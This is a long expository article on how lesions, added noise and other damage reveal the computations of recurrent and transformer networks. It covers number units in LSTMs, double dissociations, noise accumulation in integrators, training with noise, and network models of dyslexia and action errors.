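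Another lesion silenced all negatively tuned units, those whose activity falls as the value of an offer rises. The input weights are all excitatory, so this tuning must arise from inhibition within the network. Silencing these units substantially reduced accuracy on all five tasks. Battista and colleagues conclude that the units are critical for comparing values. They may well be right, but silencing units would also harm all five tasks if the networks were simply fragile. The selection criterion was lenient, requiring only a statistically significant negative slope, and with about 5,000 trials per task a correlation of −0.03 is enough. The silenced group may therefore have been a large part of each network, so a comparison with silencing the same number of other units would matter.

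On the risky task, they also silenced whole pools of units that shared a type and a preferred variable. Silencing inhibitory units selective for one of the two choices had the largest effect on whether the network completed trials. Accuracy depended on a much broader set of units. Silencing choice-selective inhibitory units, or excitatory units that tracked the value of the chosen offer, reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing choice-selective excitatory units. Selective excitatory units were much more numerous, so the inhibitory ones probably mattered more per unit.

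The most selective results came from silencing clusters of units with similar patterns of variance across the five tasks. Silencing the cluster for either the sequential or the ternary task impaired that task and left the others largely intact. Together, these two results meet the stricter test, because performance on each task was worse after its own lesion than after the other. Silencing a shared cluster severely impaired all five tasks. Similar clusters appeared in all 20 networks, but Battista and colleagues ran these lesions on only one of them.

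### Two units for grammatical number

In the agreement test, a language model is given the start of a sentence, such as "the boys near the car", and the probabilities it assigns to "greet" and "greets" as the next word are compared. The model scores as correct if it gives the right form the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. This example is hard because the nearest noun, "car", is singular while the subject, "boys", is plural. To choose correctly, the model has to hold the subject's grammatical number in its state and ignore the later noun.

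Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, applied this test to an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. It had two layers of 650 units each. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and tested the network on 600 sentences of each kind. Two units in the second layer stood out. In the table, scores are percentages and a dash marks a loss of less than 10%.

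| Sentence | Intact | Unit 776 silenced | Unit 988 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Results for the two conflicting sentence types easily meet the stricter test. With a singular subject, accuracy is 54% without unit 988 and at least 77% without unit 776. With a plural subject, it is 48% without unit 776 and at least 82% without unit 988. Chance variation with 600 sentences is about two percentage points. Lakretz and colleagues replicated their key findings in models with different starting weights or settings.

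The two units also have strong and opposite connections to singular and plural verb forms in the output. Silencing unit 776 might therefore just remove a push towards plural verbs, whether or not the unit remembers anything. That account would predict some harm to "the boys greet" too, unless the correct form has a wide margin there. The activity of the units supports the memory account more directly. Each LSTM unit has a memory cell that follows the rule

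$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde C_t$$

where $\tilde C_t$ is the new content, and the forget gate $f_t$ and input gate $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. With $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the cell keeps its old content and takes in nothing new. In both units the gates behaved roughly like this between the subject and the verb, and the cells held the subject's number past the second noun.

Agreement over short distances survived because other units also encode grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on the rest of the network and could read out the subject's number for several words, until the next noun's number replaced it. They found ten units that track the number of the latest noun. Silencing those ten, with or without the two long-distance units, lowered accuracy on easy sentences more than silencing random sets of the same size did. A search that silences one unit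 at a time would have missed all ten. The ten-unit lesion was scored only on the easier sentences, so it doesn't show that long-distance agreement can survive without those units. The evidence is still a single dissociation, and the spared task, short-distance agreement, is the easier one.

A third unit, 1150, seems to control the gates of the two number units. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops afterwards, and its unusually strong connections open the number units' forget gates and close their input gates. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), a follow-up, describes this pattern as consistent across various sentence constructions. In four of five tests, silencing unit 1150 together with other units that track syntax impaired agreement across an intervening noun significantly more than random lesions did,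 and the fifth result fell just short of significance. Together, the selective deficit, memory trace and wiring pattern make long-distance agreement one of the clearest cases of local computation in a trained recurrent network.

### Later results on transformers

Most recent work on language uses transformers, which are not recurrent, so the results below are relevant to choosing which units to silence but not to recurrent computation.

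*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compares targeted and random silencing of units in seven transformers across 67 grammatical phenomena. Silencing the most responsive 0.5% of units lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for random units. When 5% of units were silenced, accuracy fell by 15.2 points with targeted silencing and 12.7 with random silencing. At that size, even random silencing does so much general damage that it obscures most of the selective effect, which is a good reason to keep targeted lesions small.

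Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used a standard localizer from brain imaging, which picks units by the difference in their activity between two sets of stimuli. In 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, silencing the top 1% of units it picked for social or mathematical reasoning did no more harm than silencing random units. Silencing the mathematics units impaired social reasoning more than silencing the social reasoning units did.

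By contrast, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports a large selective effect in six transformers. Disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons for one task lowered performance by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, not just their activity. This may help explain the contrast, since a unit can respond strongly to a task without having much influence on the result, but the models and tasks also differ.

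### Can a network without separate parts do the same?

Psychologists have argued for decades about what a double dissociation proves. Plaut's *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* sets out the traditional reasoning, which assumes that the mind consists of discrete components, each with its own function, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one component and leaves the rest intact. Selective deficits then identify the components. Many people want to use this reasoning to prove that the mind consists of such components, but it already assumes that.

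Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artifical Neural Networks*, tested the inference by training small feedforward networks on two tasks and damaging them. Double dissociations appeared in small networks without separate parts, but not in larger networks that distributed their computation more widely. A simple model shows why size matters. Let each of $N$ units make its own contribution to task A and another to task B. Draw all the contributions independently from one exponential distribution, so that most are small and a few are large, and let losses add up. Silencing a random fraction $q$ of the units costs each task a share $q$ on average, and the difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of about

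$$\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{N}}$$

With a fifth of the units silent, this is 18 percentage points for 10 units and 1.8 for 1,000. In the small network, an experimenter who tries random lesions will soon find one that spares A and another that spares B.

Short tests can also produce false dissociations, in networks of any size. If a damaged network has a true accuracy of 70% on each of two tasks and is tested on 20 items per task, about one lesion in twenty will show a gap of 30 points or more by chance. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) present what they call apparent double dissociations in a network, again feedforward, with a single route and a single mechanism.

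Double dissociations can also arise in recurrent networks, and not only by chance. In 1995 Plaut described one in a recurrent network that pronounces words by way of their meanings. Some lesions did more harm to abstract words and others to concrete words, although the network had no separable component for either. The effects also varied between individual lesions of equal size, which is a reason for caution when drawing conclusions from single patients. *Commentary on Thomas* cites Plaut's work in arguing against uncritically inferring separate components from a double dissociation. Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably reveal cognitive structure, so each case needs to be assessed individually alongside other evidence.

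A network's size offers less protection against misleading dissociations when experimenters choose which units to silence, as they did in the multitask networks. In the same model with a very large number of units, if the fifth that contribute most to task A relative to task B are silenced, task A loses 48% and task B only 10%. Silencing the fifth that contribute most to B relative to A reverses the figures. This double dissociation passes the stricter test and isn't caused by chance or short tests. Yet the units differ only by degree and don't form separate groups, although a clustering method would still divide them into groups.

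The distribution of the units' contributions can distinguish separate groups from graded contributions when lesions can't. If $a$ and $b$ are a unit's contributions to tasks A and B, the ratio $(a-b)/(a+b)$ is 1 for a unit that serves only A and −1 for one that serves only B. In the graded model every value between −1 and 1 is equally common, while two separate groups would give a peak at each end. Battista and colleagues plotted this ratio for every pair of their tasks, using the variance of each unit's activity as its contribution. Some pairs resembled the two-peak pattern, which supports separate groups for those tasks. Other pairs had a large peak at zero and smaller ones at the ends, as expected if most units served both tasks. Variance is an indirect measure, because a unit's activity can vary without affecting the choice. The loss on each task after silencing each unit alone would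 be a more direct one.

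## Adding noise to inputs and activity

Adding noise to the inputs or activity perturbs the network's state but leaves its weights intact. The dynamics shrink perturbations in stable directions, while perturbations in neutral directions, such as along a line attractor, accumulate. Raising the noise until performance falls therefore measures how stable the dynamics are, not how many units produce them.

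### How noise builds up

Take a single memory variable that receives fresh Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \xi_t$$

With $a = 1$ this is a perfect integrator, like the stored value on a line attractor, and with $a$ below 1 it is a leaky one. New noise is independent of old noise, so each step turns a variance of $V$ into $a^2V + \sigma^2$. Starting from an exact value, this gives

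$$\mathrm{Var}(x_t) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-a^{2t}}{1-a^2} \quad (a<1) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(x_t) = t\,\sigma^2 \quad (a=1)$$

| $a$ | Noise after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Stored value left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 σ | 2.3 σ | 2.3 σ | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 3.0 σ | 6.6 σ | 7.1 σ | 37% |
| 1 | 3.2 σ | 10 σ | 32 σ | 100% |

Noise in the leaky variables levels off, but the stored value fades. If the value was 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.05, after 100 steps the perfect integrator holds 1 with a noise of 0.5, while the variable with $a = 0.99$ holds 0.37 with a noise of 0.33. The perfect integrator collects the most noise but is still the best memory. A network can't damp noise along the direction that stores a graded value without erasing the value, so it can only damp noise along other directions.

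*Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory* describes the same process in a ring attractor, where noise makes the stored angle wander at random. *Slow diffusive dynamics in a chaotic balanced neural network* compares such wandering with ordinary decay, in a model with 100,000 neurons in each population. The stored value could range from about −0.2 to 0.2 and decayed with a time constant of about ten seconds. Over a one-second delay, it wandered with a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is about as much as decay changes a value of 0.1. Decay is identical on every trial, so a readout may be able to correct for it, but no readout can correct for the random wandering.

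A memory stored in separate attractors responds to noise differently from one stored in a perfect integrator, because an error requires a rare escape from one attractor to another. The standard formula for such escapes gives the average time that a bit lasts in a single tanh unit with a weight of 1.5 onto itself and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. If the noise would make the unit fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.1 without feedback, the bit lasts about 42 days. At 0.15 it lasts about four minutes, and at 0.2 about nine seconds. In a perfect integrator, doubling the noise only doubles the error. If both were tested with increasing noise over a delay of a few seconds, the integrator's memory would degrade gradually and the attractor memory would fail abruptly, although each system stores its memory in a single variable.

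### Where the noise enters

With one input channel, input noise always pushes the state along the same pattern of units. In an integrator, this pattern has to overlap with the direction along which the network stores its running total, because otherwise the network couldn't integrate the signal. Input noise therefore accumulates exactly as the signal does. Adding units doesn't average the noise out, since they all receive the same noise. In a switch, input noise that is too weak to flip the state has no lasting effect.

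Global activity noise, drawn independently for each unit, spreads over as many directions as there are units. In a network of 100 units, only 1% of the noise variance falls along any one direction, and a random push of length 1 typically moves the stored value by about 0.1. A push of the same length along the direction that stores the value moves it by 1. (Where the left and right eigenvectors of the memory differ, a push along the left one is the most effective.) Global noise therefore mostly perturbs directions in which the network stores nothing, and a network that tolerates it well may still be easy to disrupt with one aimed push.

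### Directed pushes in trained networks

Pushing a network's activity in a chosen direction can also reveal which parts of a representation depend on one another. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, trained recurrent networks to plan routes in an environment where the reward at each location changed from one step to the next. After planning, a network's activity represented the whole route at once, with a separate pattern for the location at each future step. The researchers chose a case with two good routes of similar value, let the network settle on the better one, and pushed its activity towards a single location on the other. The original route persisted after weak pushes, but a strong push switched the representation to the entire alternative route, including time steps that hadn't been pushed directly.

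When the push ended, the trained network returned to the original route, but a version with weights set by hand kept the new one. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the trained network has only one stable resting state without a push. A sustained push acts like an extra input, and this one evidently moved the resting state. An experimenter who recorded activity only during the push could easily have mistaken the result for a second attractor. The push's effect spread to other time steps, which is good evidence that recurrent weights link the parts of the plan. The weights between patterns for successive steps also resembled the map of the environment, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for maps of other environments.

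In some networks, activity has to follow a trajectory instead of resting at one point. Goudar and Buonomano (2018), in *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to receive a spoken digit and then write it with a simulated pen. They recorded the activity that an untrained network produced for one utterance of a digit, then trained the units to repeat that activity for other utterances, from any starting state and with background noise. When they applied a strong 25-millisecond pulse to a network of 2,100 units a tenth of the way into the writing, the pen briefly left its path and then returned.

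A separate image classifier scored the written digits. Its accuracy fell gradually as the pulses grew stronger, which the paper calls graceful degradation, though the curve averages over digits and randomly chosen pulses. Pulses during the spoken digit did less harm than pulses during the writing. Goudar and Buonomano attribute this to the input stabilizing the network's activity. Timing may also have contributed, because the effect of a pulse halfway through the spoken digit had time to fade before the scored writing began.

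Without such training, strong random weights make these networks chaotic. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* cites sensitivity to noise among the reasons to doubt that the brain measures time with chaotic networks. In ten untrained networks of 800 units, a tiny difference between two runs grew about 1,200-fold per second. After training on one input, the difference hardly grew during the trained response, but it still grew about 20-fold per second after an untrained input. Noise tolerance here is specific to the trained trajectory, so a test with one input doesn't show how well the network's other responses tolerate noise.

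Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, looked for the source of robustness in the networks' fixed points. They trained LSTM controllers for a simulated four-legged robot, propagating errors back over 16 time steps for one and only 4 for the other. The 16-step controller recovered reliably from sideways shoves of at least three times the robot's weight, while the 4-step controller withstood 2.5 times the weight from one side and 1.5 times from the other. With the sensory input set to zero, the 16-step controller had three fixed points, two of them attractors. The 4-step controller had seven, including four saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. When commanded to stand still, the robot stood under the 16-step controller but stepped in place under the 4-step one.

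This comparison involves only two controllers, and the length of training sequences could have changed other things besides the number of fixed points. The fixed points also describe the network without sensory input, which a walking robot receives constantly. Recovery doesn't require recurrence either, since a controller with no recurrent units did better than both LSTMs when none of the controllers had met random shoves in training.

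Rush and colleagues also pushed the recurrent state directly. A push along the state's current direction of motion shifted the phase of the gait, while a perpendicular push had practically no effect. A push along a minor pattern of activity had little effect even when it lined up with the motion. Like position on a line attractor, the phase of a cycle is neutral because the dynamics do not pull the network toward any particular phase.

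### Training with noise

Many researchers add noise during training to make a network more robust. To see why this works, suppose training adds noise $\xi_s$ to the state at each step $s$, and the loss $L$ depends on the final state $h_T$. A small push at step $s$ reaches the end as $J_{T,s}\,\xi_s$, where the matrix $J_{T,s}$ multiplies together the effects of all the steps in between. Expanding the loss to second order and averaging over the noise removes the terms that are linear in $\xi_s$ and leaves

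$$\mathbb{E}[L] \approx L_0 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_s \mathrm{tr}\!\left(J_{T,s}^\top H\, J_{T,s}\right) + \dots$$

where $L_0$ is the loss without noise and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the final state. The dots stand for a term of the same order that comes from the curvature of the dynamics. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) derives a penalty of this kind for small noise in a general class of recurrent networks. Training with noise thus amounts approximately to training without it while penalising dynamics that amplify disturbances.

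For the single memory variable, the sum is proportional to the variance calculated earlier. Over 100 steps it comes to 5.3 for $a = 0.9$, 100 for $a = 1$ and almost 170,000 for $a = 1.05$. Unstable dynamics make the penalty extremely large, but memory also increases it, so training has to balance the penalty against task performance. The two don't always conflict, because the matrix $H$ gives zero weight to errors in directions that don't affect the loss.

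A network can also make its signals large relative to the noise. In *Training Recurrent Neural Networks against Noisy Computations during Inference*, Qin and Vucinic (2018) gave an LSTM images of handwritten digits one row at a time and added noise after every matrix multiplication. As the noise's standard deviation rose from 0 to 1, the accuracy of a conventionally trained network fell from 98.7% to 12.5%. A network trained at the highest noise level stayed above 98% at every level tested. The accuracy of a simpler network without gates fell from 98% to 15% after conventional training, but stayed above 94% after training with noise.

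The LSTM's mean squared weight rose from 0.013 to 0.037, which makes a typical weight about 1.7 times as large. If the activity stayed the same, the signals into each unit would be 1.7 times stronger, and noise of 1 would do about as much harm as noise of 0.6 did before. Qin and Vucinic also suggest that larger weights make the network more resistant to noise. Scaling the test noise to the size of each unit's summed input could show how much of the improvement is due to signal strength. The LSTM's design also helped, because noise reached its memory cells only through the gates and the new content.

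Tanh networks can also resist noise simply by making their activity larger, because a saturated unit barely responds to noise. Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, ruled this out by penalising activity until it was about equally large in networks trained with and without noise. Their 256-unit networks compared the frequencies of two signals separated by a delay. The network trained with noise still tolerated more noise than the other, including noise stronger than it was trained with.

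The distance between the pushed and unpushed trajectories hardly depended on the training noise, although one would expect a network trained with noise to return closer to its original trajectory after a push. The training noise did change the direction of the errors. They began as random displacements in all 256 dimensions, and in the noise-trained network they later became more concentrated in ten. The network stored the first frequency as the amplitude of a slow oscillation, so an error along the trajectory shifts the phase and does no harm. This fits the role of $H$ in the penalty, but the concentration alone doesn't prove it, because one of the ten dimensions could be the amplitude. Comparing the amplitudes of pushed and unpushed trajectories would be a more direct test.

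Slower units reduce noise too. If noise of a fixed strength drives a perfect integrator with time constant $\tau$, the variance of the stored value is proportional to $1/\tau^2$. In *Random noise promotes slow heterogeneous synaptic dynamics*, Rungratsameetaweemana, Kim and colleagues let training adjust each unit's synaptic time constant, up to 125 milliseconds. The networks had to judge whether two stimuli, 250 milliseconds apart, had the same sign. Without noise, 33 of 50 networks learned the task, and at the highest noise level all 50 did. Compared with the networks trained without noise, those 50 tolerated more noise in tests and could bridge longer delays. Their recurrent weights were no different in size, but their synapses were slower, especially those of the inhibitory units.

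Slow synapses weren't enough by themselves. When Rungratsameetaweemana and colleagues raised the time constants in a network trained without noise, its performance dropped, presumably because the other parameters had adapted to faster synapses. On two tasks without a delay, training noise brought no benefit and slowed learning. The penalty that noise puts on sensitive dynamics favors slower ones because, as the table above shows, a fast leak loses the memory faster than it reduces the noise.

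### Noisy hardware

One practical reason to train with noise is to prepare networks for analogue chips that store each weight as the conductance of a memory device. These chips save energy but calculate imprecisely. An error in writing a weight stays fixed, like the weight noise described earlier, but the error in reading it changes each time. This read noise resembles activity noise, except that its size depends on the activity that the weight multiplies, so a silent unit contributes none.

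*QS4D* (2025) reports that training state space models with coarsely rounded parameters makes them more resilient to read noise, and *IMSSA* (2024) found that it also helps an audio classifier of this type tolerate write noise. Rounding errors probably act as a mild disturbance that the model learns to tolerate. Each state element in these models follows the leaky-integrator equation independently. The same update noise eventually builds up to nearly ten times as much variance in an element with $a = 0.99$ as in one with $a = 0.9$, so the slowest elements should need the most protection.

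In Mamba models with disturbed weights, *HPD* (2025) identifies the final block and the output projections, the layers that carry results out of a block, as the most sensitive parts. The recurrence therefore isn't always the weak point, though an experimenter who disturbed the whole model and looked only at its overall score might wrongly blame it.

The kind of noise used in training also matters. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, note that most noise training uses idealised noise that misses much of the variation in real chips. They simulated more realistic noise in the forward pass and left it out of the gradient calculation, which improved image classification accuracy by up to 5.3%. Research on noise training also continues for transformers, as in *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

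### Noise tolerance and lesion tolerance

Few studies have directly tested whether training with noise protects a network against lesions. The noise-trained fruit-fly compass networks described earlier come closest, but they were trained with noise in the weights as well as the activity.

Rungratsameetaweemana and colleagues provide indirect evidence from two example networks, one trained with noise and one without. They used the inverse participation ratio to measure how widely each network's slow patterns of activity were spread across units. For a pattern $v$ of length 1, this ratio, $\sum_i v_i^4$, is 1 if a single unit carries the pattern and $1/k$ if $k$ units share it equally. The noise-trained network had lower ratios, so its slow patterns involved more units. The researchers infer that a disturbance would have to affect more units to destabilise this network. Silencing units in many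 such pairs of networks would test this.

The robot controllers show the opposite pattern. Rush and colleagues report that fragile controllers, which were worse at recovering from shoves, kept walking when the experimenters set the recurrent state to zero. They tolerated this better than the other controllers did, which suggests that they relied more on sensory input and less on recurrence.

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024), the same group later combined the two kinds of test. Robots trained on rough terrain recovered from a shove of three times body weight 21.0% of the time, and 76.1% of the time if training also included random forces. The shove was closer to the training conditions than its force suggests, because it lasted only 80 milliseconds. The training forces never exceeded 0.24 times body weight along any axis, but they lasted a second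 on average, so the strongest delivered the same total impulse (0.24 × 1 = 3 × 0.08). The researchers also held selected units at their average activity while shoving the robot. This can identify units that matter for recovery, which a lesion during undisturbed walking might miss.

In theory, tolerance to noise and tolerance to silenced units need not go together. Enlarging the linear memory from 100 units to 10,000 cuts the variance from independent unit noise by a factor of 100 but does not change the drift after a given share of the units is silenced. In the distributed switch, stronger feedback improves both kinds of tolerance. If a single unit runs the switch, stronger feedback protects the bit from noise but not from the loss of that unit.

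For the same reason, noise tolerance can't show whether a computation is distributed or local, and the single-unit switch can even tolerate more noise than the distributed one. In a very large distributed switch with feedback of 1.5, independent noise averages out, so chance flips almost never happen. But the noise also pushes individual units into the flat part of tanh, which weakens their average feedback. Once the noise is strong enough to make an isolated unit fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.85, the effective feedback falls below 1 and the memory disappears, however many units share it. At that noise level, a single unit with a weight of 4 onto itself keeps its bit for several thousand time constants.

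Adding noise to one unit at a time helps distinguish the local switch from the distributed one. Strong enough noise on the local switch's vital unit flips the bit, while noise on any of its other 99 units does nothing. Noise on any single unit of the distributed switch has little effect.

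## Do different kinds of damage have the same effect?

The kind of damage may affect both how much a network can tolerate and which errors it makes. A researcher who models brain injury can either cut connections or add noise if both cause the same errors, but if the errors differ, the choice becomes part of the theory. Several researchers have tested this by damaging the same network in different ways.

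### A reading network that confuses words

*Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the network that Hinton and Shallice had damaged. The network derived the meanings of 40 short words from their spelling. The words came from five categories, such as animals and foods. Twenty-eight letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 meaning units, each standing for a feature such as "has legs". The meaning units also exchanged signals with 60 "clean-up" units, and this loop made each word's meaning an attractor.

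Besides cutting connections and removing units, Hinton and Shallice added random numbers to the weights. (Guest and colleagues describe this as noise on the units' activity, but Plaut and Shallice, like Small's *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models* (1991), describe it as noise on the weights.) A trial counted as a response only if the final pattern was close to one word's meaning and clearly further from every other word's. Otherwise it counted as an omission. Reading "cat" as "cot" counted as a visual error, because the words share letters. Reading it as "dog" counted as a semantic error, as "rat" both visual and semantic, and as "mug" unrelated.

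Lesions at almost every site produced a higher ratio of visual, semantic and mixed errors to unrelated errors than random guessing would. People with deep dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder, make the same mixture of errors. The lesion site mainly changed the proportions, with more visual errors after damage near the letters and more semantic errors after damage near the meanings. In a similar network that Plaut and Shallice trained, 21.5% of the errors after cuts near the letters were unrelated to the word, compared with 52% for random guesses.

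According to Guest and colleagues, Plaut and Shallice found that cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to the weights caused equivalent deficits. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that a recurrent reading network made both visual and semantic errors when it was lesioned and also when its input was degraded. Healthy people make both kinds of error when they try to recognise degraded words.

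### How an attractor turns one word into another

"Cat" and "cot" look alike, so their letters evoke similar patterns at first, and the clean-up loop has to separate these patterns because the meanings are very different. Each meaning has a basin of attraction, the set of starting patterns from which activity flows to that meaning. Training places the boundary between two basins so that each word starts on the correct side. If damage moves the boundary, the starting pattern for "cat" can fall in the basin of "cot", and the loop then produces the meaning of "cot". Words with similar meanings have neighbouring attractors, so a small distortion can also make the network read "cat" as "dog".

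The single tanh unit with a weight of 2 onto itself is a small example of this. Its boundary is at 0, so if it starts at +0.1, it settles at +0.96. If damage elsewhere gives the unit an unwanted constant input of −0.2, the boundary moves to about +0.2, and the unit settles at −0.97 from the same start. The damage therefore produces a full-strength wrong answer rather than weakening the right one. The effect is the same whether the −0.2 comes from a cut connection, a missing unit or a changed weight. Degraded input can cause the same error without moving the boundary, by shifting the start from +0.1 to −0.1.

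Plaut and Shallice tested the role of attractors by comparing two networks with the clean-up loop in different places. In each, they cut 30% of the connections from the intermediate units to the meaning units. The network with its loop after the cut gave the right word on 42.9% of trials and a wrong word on 4.1%. The network with its loop before the cut gave the right word on only 14.1% of trials but never gave a wrong word. This is good evidence that wrong words arise when an intact attractor completes a damaged pattern.

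Guest and colleagues also cite a 1995 study by Bullinaria and Chater that compared five kinds of damage in feedforward networks. Bullinaria and Chater attributed the differences to chance in the individual lesions. They found that in larger networks, scaling down all the weights approximated the other kinds of damage with the least noise. This makes sense for random cuts, which weaken the weights on average and add random variation that averages out over many connections. It is less obvious for weight noise, which adds random variation but doesn't weaken the weights on average.

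### Two diseases in one network

In 2007, Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues argued that different kinds of damage have different effects. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, generally lose knowledge of all kinds of objects. People who have had herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, often have more trouble with living things than with artefacts. Lambon Ralph and colleagues reproduced the general loss by cutting connections in a network and the selective loss by adding noise to its weights. They suggested that cutting connections "dims" all attractors, while noise "distorts" them, which makes the network confuse similar items. Distortion should affect animals most because they share many features.

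Their network, the hub-and-spoke model, has a hub of recurrently connected units that exchanges signals with three other groups of units, for names, visual features and verbal descriptions. Guest and colleagues trained it on two sets of 48 items, each described by 216 binary features. One set came with published software for the model, and they generated the other from a statistical template in the model's original 2004 description. Neither was the exact set from the 2007 study.

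They trained 20 networks on each set and damaged every network ten times at each level. They cut 2.5% to 50% of the connections, added uniform noise with limits from ±0.05 to ±1, removed hub units with a probability of up to 1, or multiplied the weights by a factor between 0.75 and 0.55. To test naming, they presented an item's visual features for two cycles, let the network run for five more, and took the most active name unit as the answer if its activity exceeded 0.5.

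The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the area between the degradation curves for artefacts and animals. A positive value means that damage reduced performance more for animals than for artefacts.

| Damage | Software items | Template items |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to +0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Weight noise | +0.068 to +0.079 | +0.014 to +0.026 |
| Removing hub units | +0.001 to +0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
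| Scaling weights | +0.007 to +0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

With the software items, the 2007 result held. Cutting connections affected animals and artefacts equally, and noise affected animals more. With the template items, noise still affected animals more, but cutting now affected artefacts more, which is the opposite of the encephalitis pattern. Some patients with damage further back in the left temporal lobe do show this reverse deficit. (Each kind of damage has its own scale, so the signs in a column are comparable but the sizes are not.)

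The scaling results fit poorly with the idea of dimming. Shrinking every weight by the same factor should be the purest way to make attractors shallower, yet it harmed animals more with one set and artefacts more with the other. Guest and colleagues also object that cutting connections can't be described as dimming, because only 43% to 54% of the weights were positive and a random cut therefore removes inhibition as well as excitation. This objection is weaker, because cutting a random tenth of the weights reduces any summed input, positive or negative, by a tenth on average, just as scaling every weight down by a tenth does.

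### What the training items contributed

The same lesion to the same network gave different results with different sets of items, so Guest and colleagues looked for the relevant difference between the sets. The number of features was a better candidate than how tightly the attractors were packed. An animal had about 42 features in the software set and 36 in the template set, while an artefact had about 25 in both. Packing did not explain the results, because animals were slightly closer together than artefacts in both sets, by similar amounts.

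In the supplement, Guest and colleagues tested the effects of the number of features and the similarity between items separately. They scrambled the features so that animals still had more features than artefacts but no longer resembled one another. Cutting connections harmed artefacts more, while noise harmed both about equally. In another set, all categories had similar numbers of features, but only the artefacts resembled one another. Both kinds of damage harmed artefacts more. Having many features protected items against cut connections, and resembling other items made them vulnerable to both kinds of damage.

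A simple calculation suggests why the number of features matters differently for cuts and noise. Suppose a hub unit should receive a total input of 1 from $n$ active features, each with a weight of $1/n$. Cutting a fraction $q$ of the connections lowers the input to $1-q$ on average, and adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight leaves the average at 1. The random spread around these averages is

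$$\text{cutting: } \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{noise: } \sigma\sqrt{n}$$

Cutting a tenth of the connections gives a spread of 0.060 with 25 features and 0.046 with 42, while noise gives $5\sigma$ and $6.5\sigma$. Extra features thus reduce the spread caused by cuts but increase the spread caused by noise. This fits the results for cutting, but it also implies that noise should have harmed animals more in the scrambled set, which it didn't.

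The main paper states that template items behaved like the software items once their animals had about as many features, but the supplement shows that adding features wasn't enough. One modified set gave animals even more features than the software set did, and it still behaved much like the original template items. The set that did behave like the software items also had stronger correlations among the animals.

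The effect did not require recurrence. Guest and colleagues trained 300 feedforward networks, which have no attractors, on each set of items. With both sets, noise impaired the identification of living things more than artefacts, and cutting did the reverse. Attractors may still contribute to the effect in the recurrent model, but a difference between cutting and noise is not evidence that a network has them.

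### Making tea and coffee

Guest and colleagues' other case was a network that Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut had built in 2004 to carry out everyday routines. At each step, the network received a description of the objects it was looking at and holding, and chose an action such as picking up a spoon. Context units fed the hidden layer's previous state back into that layer, which let the network keep track of its place in the routine. It was trained on four 37-step ways of making coffee, two 20-step ways of making tea, and more than 250 single actions.

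Botvinick and Plaut had added noise to the context units, which produced errors like those of people with action disorganisation syndrome, who leave out, repeat or insert actions after brain damage. Guest and colleagues repeated this with 12 trained networks, running each 500 times on each drink. They added fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the context units at every step. In separate tests, they added fixed noise of 0.05 to the recurrent weights, cut 5% of the recurrent connections, or removed context units with a probability of 5%.

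All four kinds of damage produced the same pattern of errors, which clustered at the boundaries between subtasks, for instance after adding the coffee and before adding the sugar. Over a wider range of damage levels, mild to moderate damage mostly caused errors that involved whole subtasks, while severe damage disrupted the actions within them. The networks tended to omit subtasks when making coffee and insert extra ones when making tea.

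The training routines explain this difference. Coffee and tea share many steps, but only coffee takes cream. When a damaged network confuses the two contexts while making coffee, it continues as if making tea and omits the cream. The reverse confusion makes it add cream to tea. Like the reading errors, these errors depend on which learned states are similar, so it makes sense that several kinds of random damage would cause them.

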